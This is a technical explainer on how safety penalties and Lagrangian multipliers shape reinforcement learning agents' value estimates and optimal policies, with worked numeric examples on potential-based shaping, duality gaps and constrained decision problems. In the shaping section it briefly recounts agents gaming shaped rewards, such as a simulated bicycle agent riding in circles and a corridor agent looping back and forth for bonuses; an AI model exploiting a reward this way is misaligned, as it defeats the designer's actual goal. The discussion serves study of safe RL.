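# How safety penalties change an agent's learned values, and what those values reveal about its trade-offs

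## What is a safety penalty, and what do an agent's value estimates measure?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number, called a reward, and it adjusts its behavior to get a higher total reward in the future. A safety penalty is an amount the designer subtracts from the reward whenever the program does something unsafe. For example, a delivery robot might earn one point for each parcel it delivers and lose half a point each time it brushes against a person.

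A safety penalty can change which behaviour is best, or only how fast the agent learns. Either way, it can also change what the agent learns to predict. Training usually produces a network that predicts how well things will go. Whether that network, or the agent's behaviour, shows what the agent values depends on exactly what the network predicts.

### States, rewards and values

The program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each step the agent is in a state s, a description of everything about the situation that affects what happens next. It picks an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and a new state. A policy π is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network.

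Designers train an agent to maximize its total reward over time, and most count later rewards for less. They multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The discounted total is called the return. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey of the field, gives two reasons for discounting. The return stays finite even if the task never ends, and a quick route to a reward gives a higher return than a slow one. With γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

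The state value V(s) is the agent's expected return if it starts in state s and follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a in s and then follows its policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better action a is than the policy's average in that state.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) contains a small example that is enough for everything that follows. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions in a single state. The safe action gives a reward of 0, and the risky action gives a reward of 2.

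If γ = 0.9 and the agent chooses between the two actions by flipping a fair coin, its average reward is 1 per step, so V = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The risky action has an action value of 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 and the safe action has 9, so their advantages are +1 and −1. If the agent instead takes the risky action every time, V rises to 20. The safe action still gives no reward, but its action value rises to 18 because it includes the rewards from the risky steps that follow. Values therefore depend on the policy as well as the reward, and an action can have a large value even if it gives no reward itself.

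### How a critic learns

Outside toy problems, nobody can work out these values by hand, so the agent estimates them with a network called the critic. Methods that train a critic alongside a policy, the actor, are called actor-critic methods.

A critic learns by moving its prediction towards a target. One possible target is the return that the agent actually collected. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, a full return is noisy and becomes available only once the episode has ended. The common alternative is temporal-difference learning, which waits for a single step and fills in the rest with the critic's own prediction for the next state:

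V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next state and α is a small learning rate. The target is r + γV(s′), and the term in brackets is the gap between the target and the current prediction.

In the example, the critic's prediction starts at 0 and α = 0.1. The agent takes the risky action and receives 2. The target is 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2, so the prediction moves a tenth of the way there, to 0.2. Next the agent takes the safe action and receives 0. The target is now 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the prediction falls to 0.198. After many such steps with the coin-flipping policy, the prediction fluctuates around 10.

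Bootstrapping means using one prediction to build the target for another. It makes learning faster, but an error in one prediction spreads to others. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* notes that the method converges to the right values under suitable conditions when the critic is a lookup table, but may diverge when it is a neural network.

The policy then learns from the critic. The bracketed gap is also a rough estimate of the advantage of the action just taken, and with a perfect critic its average is exactly the advantage. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. A critic's output is a forecast of how much of a particular signal this policy will collect from this point on. If the signal or the policy changes, the forecast has to change too to stay accurate.

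### Costs, limits and the multiplier

A reward can leave out something the designer cares about. The standard example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an agent that earns reward for making paperclips and turns the whole world into a factory because its user forgot to rule that out. One remedy is to record a safety cost c, separate from the reward, whenever the agent does something unsafe.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposed this two-number set-up as the standard formalism for research on safe exploration, although OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement acknowledged that the field had no consensus on one. The set-up is called a constrained Markov decision process, or constrained decision problem for short. The problem is to find a policy that maximises J_r while keeping J_c ≤ d, where J_r and J_c are the policy's expected discounted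 totals of reward and cost, and d is the cost limit. The limit is binding if it restricts what the agent does, and slack if the agent would have stayed under it anyway.

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots on eight tasks. In four, a robot on a flat plane has to reach or push things while avoiding certain objects and areas, under a cost limit of 10 or 25. In the other four, a robot has to move forward as fast as possible under a speed restriction.

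In the small example, the risky action has a cost of 1, the safe action has a cost of 0, and the agent may take the risky action at most 75% of the time. With γ = 0.9, this limits the discounted cost to 7.5. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour multiply both totals by 1 − γ, which turns them into per-step averages and makes the limit 0.75. The coin-flipping agent complies with an average cost of 0.5, while the agent that always takes the risky action exceeds the limit with an average of 1. Because the limit applies to the expected cost, a compliant agent can still take the risky action many times in a row. An agent that takes it with probability 0.75 at each step complies, but has about a 6% chance of taking it at every one of ten consecutive steps.

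Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise one number and have no slot for a limit. The usual way round this is the Lagrangian, a device from the theory of constrained optimisation. In the notation of *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training looks for a policy π and a weight λ that solve

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J_r − λ(J_c − d)

The weight λ is the multiplier. The bracket is positive if the policy exceeds the limit and negative if it stays under. Training adjusts the policy to increase the whole expression, by earning more reward or incurring less cost, and adjusts λ to decrease it. λ therefore rises while the policy exceeds the limit, which increases the penalty on each unit of cost, and falls once the policy is under the limit. This adjustment continues until the limit holds.

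The rule for moving it is short:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

To update the multiplier λ, the algorithm measures the current policy's average cost, J_c, subtracts the limit, multiplies the difference by a step size η, and adds the result to λ. If this would make λ negative, the algorithm sets it to zero, because a negative multiplier would reward the agent for being unsafe.

Suppose, in the example, that λ starts at 0 with η = 0.1 and the agent takes the risky action 95% of the time. The excess is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.2, so λ rises to 0.02. If the agent later takes the risky action only 60% of the time, the excess is −0.15 and λ falls to 0.005. Another round at 60% would bring λ to −0.01, but the rule doesn't let λ go below 0, so it becomes 0.

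Training usually updates the policy many times for each update to the multiplier. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library OmniSafe, warns that the agent may earn little reward if η or the starting value of λ is too large, and may break the limit if they are too small. A designer can also skip the update rule and keep λ fixed throughout training, which gives the plain safety penalty described in the opening paragraph.

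### The signal the critic sees

For any given λ, the term λd is a constant that the agent's actions can't change. The remaining terms, J_r − λJ_c, equal the expected discounted sum of the penalised reward, r − λc, because expected totals add. *SHAPO* (2026), a paper on safe exploration, defines an action value as this expected discounted sum. The limit d does not appear in the penalised reward, so it affects the agent only through its effect on λ.

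A designer can build the critic in two ways. A pooled critic predicts the penalised reward as one number. For example, the baseline method in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) trains a single network on reward minus λ times cost. The alternative is to train separate critics for reward and cost, and apply λ only when the agent chooses an action or updates its policy. For example, OmniSafe's Lagrangian version of PPO, a popular policy-training algorithm, updates a reward critic and a cost critic in separate steps.

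With perfect critics, estimating reward and cost separately gives the same total as pooling them. The coin-flipping agent has a reward value of 10 and a cost value of 5, so with λ = 0.5 the total is 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 either way. But you can't recover the two values from a pooled estimate of 7.5, because a reward value of 7.5 with no cost would give the same total.

### Four things an agent's "values" can mean

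An agent's "values" can mean any of four things. All four differ for the coin-flipping agent halfway through training with λ = 0.5 and a pooled critic.

The designer wrote a reward of 0 for safe and 2 for risky, and stated the cost and its limit separately. Training used a penalised reward of 0 for safe and 1.5 for risky. The critic, if accurate, predicts 6.75 for safe and 8.25 for risky. The agent's behaviour also shows a trade-off. An observer who sees the agent choose each action half the time, and assumes it is already doing as well as it can, would conclude that it is indifferent between them.

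Inferring reward from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour distinguish the expert's true reward, the reward modified by the penalty, and the rewards an observer could infer from behaviour, and they show that confusing them causes problems when the limit changes. The coin-flipper is an easy case because more training would remove some of the disagreement. The sections below address the harder question of when the four differ in an agent that has finished learning.

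### An aim, or a training device?

There is a reasonable case for not separating reward from cost at all. If the designer really considers one unit of cost as bad as losing half a unit of reward, then r − 0.5c is what the designer wants, written as two terms for convenience. The critic is then forecasting the right quantity, and an agent that accepts a small risk for a large gain is acting as intended.

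This fits Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue against fixed penalties in general, but they think a penalty may describe the problem better than a limit does when the quantity is a soft preference, or something to trade off against performance with no clear threshold.

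Their main argument concerns the other kind of designer, who has a requirement and no exchange rate. "At most 75% risky" says nothing about how much reward a unit of cost is worth. If such a designer uses a penalty anyway, the weight is a means of getting under the limit, and in the words of Ramirez and colleagues a coefficient "has no meaning on its own". With the update rule there is even less reason to treat λ as a value, since training finds the number and nobody chose it. (The starting point is a partial exception. Ramirez and colleagues point out that any initial value other than zero is a hand-picked coefficient, though one that the rule can correct.)

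The two designers also disagree about behaviour below the limit. Spoor and colleagues, following Ray and colleagues, note that safety requirements tend to saturate: once the agent meets the threshold, reducing the cost further makes it no safer in the sense the designer intended. In the example, a drop from 60% risky to 50% is worth nothing to a designer who cares only about the 75% limit, yet with λ = 0.5 it still reduces the agent's penalty by 0.05 per step. A designer who meant the penalty to trade risk off against reward would say the agent deserves that reduction.

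Both designers can end up running the same code. Ramirez and colleagues observe that a fixed penalty is the Lagrangian method with the multiplier's step size set to zero, and at any given λ the policy update is identical. So we can't tell from the formula r − λc whether λ reflects the designer's values. That depends on whether the designer would have defended that exchange rate if asked before training.

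## When does a penalty change which behaviour is best, and when only the speed of learning?

A designer may want a penalty to guide an agent while it learns without changing which policy is best. Some added rewards do this. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a family of rewards that can be added to any task without changing the best policy, and showed that any reward outside the family will change it in some tasks. Most safety penalties fall outside this family, so they can change which policy is best. Whether a penalty does so depends on the task and the size of the multiplier.

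### Added rewards that cancel out

Researchers call extra rewards that guide learning "shaping", and careless shaping easily goes wrong. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simpler example with a short row of states, where each step earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so moving back and forth earns 1 every two steps. Without discounting, the agent does best by doing this forever and never reaching the goal.

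The remedy is to take the bonus back when the agent turns around. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each move from s to s′. If the potential rises by 3 with each state along the row, a step back loses 3 on top of its usual cost. A step forward and a step back then total −2, the same as before the designer added anything.

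To see why this works in general, take any run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted total of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. After T steps, only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent's actions cannot change its starting state, so every policy's return from s₀ changes by the same amount and the same policy remains best.

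The same sum, started from any later state, gives the effect on the values:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Klassen points out that these equations hold for every policy, including bad ones, so a nearly best policy still falls short of the best by the same amount. The advantage, Q − V, doesn't change.

The small example has one state, so its potential is a single number. If Φ = 10 and γ = 0.9, the extra reward is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 at every step, whichever action the agent takes. For the agent that always takes the risky action, both action values fall by 10, from 20 and 18 to 10 and 8. An accurate critic now predicts half the return it did before, but the best action is the same.

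### What the converse covers

The 1999 paper also contains a converse. If an added reward is not potential-based, adding it changes the best policy in at least one task, but not necessarily in all of them. Ng and colleagues write in their abstract that other additions may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. A designer working with a particular environment and reward has already made many such assumptions. The designer has no guarantee that a penalty that isn't potential-based will leave the best policy unchanged, but it may still do so.

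The original proof allows any state to follow any other, but designers usually know more than that. For example, they may know that a robot moves on a grid and can't teleport, without knowing where the walls are. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves that even with this kind of partial knowledge, potential-based terms (with bounded potentials) are still the only additions that preserve the best policies for every reward and every set of transition probabilities the designer hasn't ruled out. The proof assumes that wherever two different next states are possible, there could be two different actions that lead to them.

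When the task is fully known, more changes to the reward can be guaranteed to preserve the best policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all such changes for a given task. Potential-based shaping is always among them, which is one reason why behaviour can at best identify a reward up to such shaping.

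### Where the guarantee breaks

The proof leaves the term γ^T Φ(s_T), which does not vanish in a task that ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent starts from a state with a potential of 0 and can reach two end states. The first earns nothing and has a potential of 1000, while the second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, shaping makes the first worth 900 and the second worth 109, so the agent chooses the first even though the second earns more reward. This reversal happens at any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

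Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step does not solve the problem, because the same imbalance can occur one state earlier. Grześ instead sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, even when a time limit cuts it off in an otherwise ordinary state. That state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

A safety designer could easily create an ordinary crash penalty by mistake. Suppose a crash ends the episode and the designer gives the crashed state a potential of −100, expecting the best policy to stay the same. A crash after T steps then adds −100γ^T to the return, and no later step cancels it.

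Potentials that depend on the action need another correction. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003) extended shaping to potentials Φ(s, a), which let a designer recommend actions as well as states. The extra reward becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action. The sum still telescopes, but the extra rewards now lower each Q-value by Φ(s, a), which differs between actions in the same state. In the small example, suppose the risky action has a potential of 3 and the safe action has 0. For the always-risky agent, the risky action's value falls from 20 to 17, while the safe action's stays at 18. An agent that picks the larger value would now choose the safe action, although the task has not changed. It has to add the potentials back before comparing the actions to make the right choice.

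Potentials may also change during training, for instance because a network is learning them. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the best policies survive this, provided that each potential is the one in force when the agent visited the state:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time the agent reached s and t′ is the time it reached s′. The terms cancel as before and leave −Φ(s₀, t₀), even if the potential never converges. The timing requirement is easy to break because many agents store past transitions and train on them again later. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of adaptive shaping, warns against updating Φ(s′) in a stored transition while keeping the old Φ(s), since the two no longer cancel. Updating both to the current potential restores the static form at that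 moment, but the shaped problem then changes slightly with each update.

### A test for any penalty

A single step in the small example shows that the safety penalty is not potential-based. Both actions start and end in the same state, so a state-based potential would give them the same extra reward, but the penalty gives 0 to one and −λ to the other.

In larger tasks the difference usually appears over two or more steps. Suppose the delivery robot can get from the loading bay to the door in two steps, through either an empty hall or a crowded one. In the crowded hall it brushes against someone on its first step and loses half a point. A potential-based term would add the same total, γ²Φ(door) − Φ(bay), on both routes, but the penalty adds 0 on the empty route and −0.5 on the crowded one. Jenner and colleagues call such a pair of two-step routes a diamond. Diamonds with unequal totals are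 common because safety penalties typically depend on what happens along the way as well as on where the agent ends up.

Their results give a test that a designer can apply to any penalty:

1. Look for two routes with the same start, the same end and the same number of steps, but different discounted penalties. One such pair is enough to show that the penalty is not potential-based. The number of steps has to match because discounting makes the same potential worth less when it arrives later.
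2. If there is no such pair, compare complete futures. From any given state, every endless run must collect the same discounted total. If they all do, the penalty is potential-based.
3. If the penalty fails either check, work out whether it is large enough to matter in this particular task.

The second check covers choices that the agent can't undo. If the agent chooses once between two roads that never meet again, no two routes end in the same state, so the first check finds nothing. A penalty on every step along the left-hand road would still favour the right-hand one. The first check also finds nothing if the state includes a count of past collisions, because a route with collisions and a route without them then never end in the same state.

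A potential-based penalty doesn't change which behaviour is best. If the robot's fastest route runs through a crowd, and its reward takes no account of people, adding such a penalty is guaranteed to leave that route the best one. The penalty can steer the robot away from people while it is still learning, but a designer who wants safer behaviour at the end of training needs a penalty that is not potential-based.

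### When the best policy survives anyway

A penalty that fails the test can still leave the best policy unchanged in a given task. The simplest case is when the best policy never incurs the cost. The penalty can't lower this policy's return or raise any other policy's, so the policy stays best however large λ is. For example, if a robot's fastest route is always empty, a penalty for brushing against people doesn't lower the return from taking it. The penalty may still break a tie by lowering the return from a crowded route that was equally fast.

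A penalty also leaves the best behaviour unchanged if every policy incurs the same expected discounted penalty from each state. A penalty of 1 per step meets this condition in a task that never ends. If the agent can end the task early, the same penalty gives it a reason to finish sooner. If crashing ends the episode, a large enough penalty per step could make a quick crash the best option.

In other cases the designer has to compare the penalty with the margin between policies. Let π* be the best policy without the penalty, and let π be an alternative with a lower cost. Then π* stays ahead as long as

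λ[J_c(π*) − J_c(π)] < J_r(π*) − J_r(π)

Increasing λ only widens the gap between π* and any policy with a higher cost. The best policy therefore changes when λ exceeds the smallest ratio of reward given up to cost avoided among the policies with a lower cost than π*.

Without its 75% limit, the small example has a threshold of 2, because always choosing the safe action gives up a return of 20 and avoids a discounted cost of 10. A single step gives the same threshold. The risky action has a penalised reward of 2 − λ, the safe action has 0, and both lead back to the same state, so their action values differ by 2 − λ. The risky action is better by 2 without a penalty, by 1 at λ = 1, and by only 0.1 at λ = 1.9. At λ = 2 the two actions tie and any mixture of them is equally good. Above 2 the safe action is better.

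This sharp threshold disappears if the agent earns a bonus for keeping its policy random. Many algorithms include such a bonus, known as entropy regularisation, with a weight called the temperature, τ. The best policy then gives every action some probability, in proportion to exp(Q/τ). In the small example the future is the same after either action, so only the immediate difference counts:

probability of risky = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2 − λ)/τ))

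| λ | Risky action's margin | Best policy without the bonus | Probability of risky, τ = 1 | Probability of risky, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | always risky | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | always risky | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | always risky | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | any mixture | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −1 | always safe | 0.27 | 0.00 |

At τ = 1, any penalty, however small, changes the best policy. Raising λ from 0 to 1 already cuts the risky action's probability from 0.88 to 0.73. At τ = 0.1, the policy barely changes until λ is close to 2, so a designer who uses a small bonus gets a threshold close to the original.

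With entropy regularisation, a penalty also changes the best policy even when the policy that was best without the entropy bonus never incurs the cost. The bonus gives every action some probability, including the costly ones, and any penalty on those shifts some of their probability to other actions. Potential-based shaping still leaves the best policy unchanged, because it lowers the value of all the actions in a state by the same amount, so their relative probabilities stay the same.

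### How a harmless penalty slows learning

A penalty below the threshold makes the best behaviour harder to find, partly because it shrinks the margin. When rewards are noisy, halving the gap between two averages means it takes about four times as many samples to tell them apart. In the small example, λ = 1.9 cuts the margin from 2 to 0.1, which would multiply the samples needed by about 400 if the noise stayed the same.

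The damage can be worse when the agent must incur costs before it reaches the reward. In a three-cell corridor, for example, the agent can step forward or retreat from each cell. Retreating ends the episode with no reward, and stepping forward from the third cell earns 10. Each step forward also has a cost of 1, with λ = 1. Without discounting, walking the whole corridor is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and retreating is worth 0, so the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged.

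Suppose the agent's value estimates all start at 0. It picks the action with the higher estimate, breaks ties with a coin flip, and ignores its estimates 10% of the time to choose at random. With no penalty, forward and retreat stay tied until the agent finds the reward, so it walks the whole corridor in one episode out of eight. With the penalty, the first step forward from each of the first two cells lowers the estimate for forward below 0, so retreat has the higher estimate. The agent then steps forward from each of those cells only by random choice, with probability 0.05. It reaches the reward with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.5, or once in 800 episodes.

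The agent also has to find the reward more than once. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first success raises the estimate for the third cell to 0.9. The estimated value of stepping forward from the second cell is then still −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, which is worse than retreating. If the designer also reduces the random choices over time, as is common, the agent may settle on retreating for good.

Potential-based terms can slow an agent down in a similar way. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that learn action values in a table. One receives shaping rewards, while the other instead starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s) for every action in state s. Wiewiora proved that the two agents make the same updates if they have the same experiences.

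For example, suppose both agents move from s to s′, where Φ(s) = 5, Φ(s′) = 8, γ = 0.9 and the task reward is 0. The shaped agent's estimates start at 0, so its first error term is just the shaping reward, 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2. The other agent gets no shaping reward, but its estimates start at 5 and 8, so its error term is also 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2. The two agents' estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that chooses actions by comparing their values will behave identically in both agents.

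A fixed potential is therefore a set of starting guesses, and bad guesses can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that if the estimates start below their true values, the time an agent needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In a deterministic environment, starting them too high keeps the growth polynomial, because the agent keeps trying actions whose estimates haven't yet fallen. A designer who gives low potentials to every state near a hazard is choosing pessimistic guesses there, and the agent may take a very long time to find a reward beyond the hazard. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) make the same point about badly chosen potentials in general, but add that the harm is limited because the best policy doesn't change.

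The equivalence is exact for tables and for potentials that stay fixed. Devlin and Kudenko showed that it fails when potentials change during training, because no starting guess can account for the changes in advance. Bahrpeyma reports a 2025 experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the whole potential measurably improved shaping in deep reinforcement learning, although in theory this does not change the best policy. The result is less surprising if you think of the constant as raising all the starting guesses at once.

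Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, tested whether an addition that preserves the best policy can still slow learning. They studied dynamic potential-based advice, which turns any advice into a potential by training a second set of value estimates on it. This potential depends on the action and changes over time. The method's inventors had argued that the agent needs no correction when it chooses actions, as long as the potential starts at zero. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this is true only for the first step, after which the agent must add back the current potential before it compares actions.

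The researchers tested both methods on a two-by-two grid, averaging the results over 50 runs. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.3 and at most 100 steps per episode. An adviser added a reward of 1 for each recommended move. When the adviser recommended moving away from the goal, the corrected method found the best route, but the original method never settled on it, even when the agent began by choosing at random 30% or 50% of the time instead of 10%.

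The researchers then switched to an adviser who recommended moving towards the goal. The corrected method again found the best route, but more slowly than an agent with no advice. Good advice made the learned potential more and more negative, because the method trains it on the advice with its sign reversed. The correction used the latest and most negative value, while earlier shaping rewards had used less negative ones. This mismatch lowered the estimates for the moves that the adviser recommended. The result shows that a guarantee about the best policy does not ensure faster learning, even with good advice, though this was a single method on a tiny task and the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones.

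### Getting the original optimum back

The simplest way to remove a penalty's effect on the final policy is to fade it out. In Behboudian and colleagues' own method, policy invariant explicit shaping, the agent learns one set of values from the task reward alone and another from the advice, and adds them only when it chooses an action. The weight on the advice starts at 1 and falls in equal steps to 0. In a 20-by-20 grid and in a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, an agent using this method with good advice learned faster than one without advice. In the two-by-two grid, it also found the best route despite bad advice.

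Fading adds another setting to tune, which is its speed. Of the four speeds the researchers tried in the two-by-two grid, fading over 50 episodes worked best with good advice and fading over 5 worked best with bad advice, so a designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't tell which to use. Fading a safety penalty can make training safer, but it has a more basic drawback, which is that the finished agent is as risky as if there had been no penalty. If λ starts at 3 in the small example and fades to 0, the best action is the safe one until λ drops below 2 and the risky one from then on.

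Another approach is to offset every extra reward before the episode ends. Researchers developed these methods for curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states and can distract it from the task, but the arithmetic is the same for a penalty. In generalised reward matching, as Bahrpeyma describes it, the designer chooses a schedule for offsetting the extra rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 1 at the first step might be offset five steps later by a bonus of 1/0.9⁵, or about 1.69, which is worth exactly 1 after discounting. The schedule can't depend on rewards that the agent has yet to receive, and it has to offset everything by the last step, so the method works only in tasks that end.

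Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), a method from 2025, drops that restriction. The agent trains separate critics for the task reward and the added reward. If the task critic rates an action below the policy's average, ADOPS lowers the added reward until the action's combined value is also below average, by at least a small amount ε. If the task critic rates the action at or above average, ADOPS raises the added reward, where necessary, until the combined value is at least average.

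Suppose the coin-flipping agent from the small example faces a penalty with λ = 3. The task critic assigns 11 to the risky action and 9 to the safe action, with an average of 10. The penalty critic predicts −15 from the state, so the combined average is −5. Without ADOPS, the penalty would bring the risky action to 11 − 3 − 0.9 × 15 = −5.5 and the safe action to 9 − 0.9 × 15 = −4.5, and the agent would learn to choose the safe action. ADOPS raises the risky action's added reward by 0.5, which brings it to −5, and lowers the safe action to −5 − ε, so the risky action again has the higher value.

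Bahrpeyma reports that ADOPS kept the benefit of curiosity bonuses in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are rare, while earlier potential-based corrections did no better than exploration without shaping. ADOPS requires training two critics accurate enough to rank the actions correctly, and its guarantee assumes that training ends in a stable policy. These requirements may well be acceptable for a curiosity bonus. But if the added reward is a safety penalty, ADOPS cancels it exactly where it would have changed the agent's final choice.

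## Can one fixed penalty stand in for a safety limit?

Suppose the designer of the small example replaces the 75% limit with a fixed penalty λ. If λ is below the threshold of 2, the best policy breaks the limit. If λ is above 2, the best policy earns nothing, although a policy could earn 1.5 per step within the limit. So only a penalty of exactly λ = 2 could stand in for the limit.

At λ = 2, the two actions tie, each with a penalised reward of 0, so every policy and every action under it has a penalised value of 0. An accurate pooled critic therefore always predicts 0. Every advantage is also 0, and nothing moves the policy towards the required mix of 25% safe and 75% risky actions. That mix is optimal at this penalty, but so is every other policy, including taking the risky action every time.

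Separate reward and cost critics keep the information that the penalised total loses. With γ = 0.9, that total is 0 for both the 75% policy and the always-risky policy. For the 75% policy, the reward critic predicts 15 and the cost critic predicts 7.5, which is exactly the limit. For the always-risky policy, they predict 20 and 10, so the cost is over the limit.

### What a zero duality gap means

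This failure seems to conflict with the well-known theorem that constrained decision problems have a "zero duality gap". But the theorem is about the best achievable total, not which policy achieves it. It's easy to misread as a guarantee that a penalty with the right λ can replace the limit. Spoor and colleagues, for example, write that training with the optimal fixed multiplier is equivalent to solving the constrained problem.

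For any λ, define

g(λ) = max over π of J_r − λ(J_c − d)

If a policy complies with the limit, J_c − d is zero or negative, so the whole expression is at least J_r. So for every λ, g(λ) is an upper bound on the reward of the best compliant policy. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and that reward.

In the small example, let p be the probability of the risky action and use per-step averages. The expression becomes

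2p − λ(p − 0.75) = (2 − λ)p + 0.75λ

For λ up to 2, p = 1 gives the largest value, 2 − 0.25λ. Beyond that, p = 0 gives the largest value, 0.75λ. The bound therefore falls from 2 at λ = 0 to 1.5 at λ = 2, then rises. This minimum equals what the 75% policy earns, so the gap is zero. But minimizing the bound gives only the value 1.5 and the multiplier 2, neither of which identifies the 75% policy.

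A plot shows why the gap closes in general. Each policy is a point, with its expected cost on the horizontal axis and its expected reward on the vertical axis. An agent can also choose between two policies at random at the start and follow that choice throughout, which gives a point on the line between them. The achievable points therefore form a convex region, and a straight line resting on its upper edge can touch any point there. The slope of that line is λ. If the edge is curved at that point, the line touches it nowhere else and λ identifies the point, but if the edge is straight, the line touches a whole segment. In the small example, the entire edge is straight, from always safe (cost 0, reward 0) to always risky (cost 1, reward 2).

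*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) states that every policy that solves the constrained problem is also among the best policies at the optimal multiplier, but a policy that is best at that multiplier may not solve the constrained problem. The paper also gives a reason to expect ties in many tasks. A task with a single reward always has a best policy that never randomises, whereas a constrained task often needs one that does. When the constrained solution has to randomise, some policy that never randomises must tie with it at the optimal multiplier.

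### Ties in larger tasks

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives an example with two states, left and right, and two rewards, a main one and a second one. An agent that starts on the right must stay there and earns 1 on each reward. An agent that starts on the left can stay and earn 0 on both, or move right and earn +1 on the main reward but −1 on the second. The designer wants to maximize the main reward while the second averages at least 0. The discount factor γ is 0, so only the first step counts.

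If the agent starts on the left 75% of the time, the best policy moves right from there with probability 1/3. Starts on the right then contribute 0.25 to the average second reward and starts on the left contribute −0.25, for a total of 0. If the agent starts on the left only 60% of the time, the best policy moves right with probability 2/3. If we add λ times the second reward to the main one, moving right is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0, so the two tie at λ = 1 for either starting rate. The same multiplier therefore goes with two different solutions and doesn't determine which one the agent should use.

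The example also shows that the best behaviour on the left depends on how often the agent starts on the right, because those starts build up a surplus that it can use elsewhere. This can't happen with a single reward, because some policy is then best from every state, wherever the agent usually starts.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use a monitoring task with three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. The agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of R₁ and R₂, and as much of the rest as possible at R₀. It can't stay at R₀ for two steps in a row, and it has to pass through R₀ to get from R₁ to R₂. Flipping a coin between the two available moves in each place solves the task, since the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

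Suppose the designer instead gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step at R₀, λ₁ for each step at R₁ and λ₂ for each step at R₂. If both weights are below 1, the best policies return to R₀ every other step. That leaves half the time for R₁ and R₂ together, but the requirements for them add up to two thirds. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the agent does best by staying at R₁ forever, and the same goes for R₂ with the weights reversed. If both weights equal 1, every step gives the same reward, so all policies tie. So no choice of weights singles out a policy that meets the requirements.

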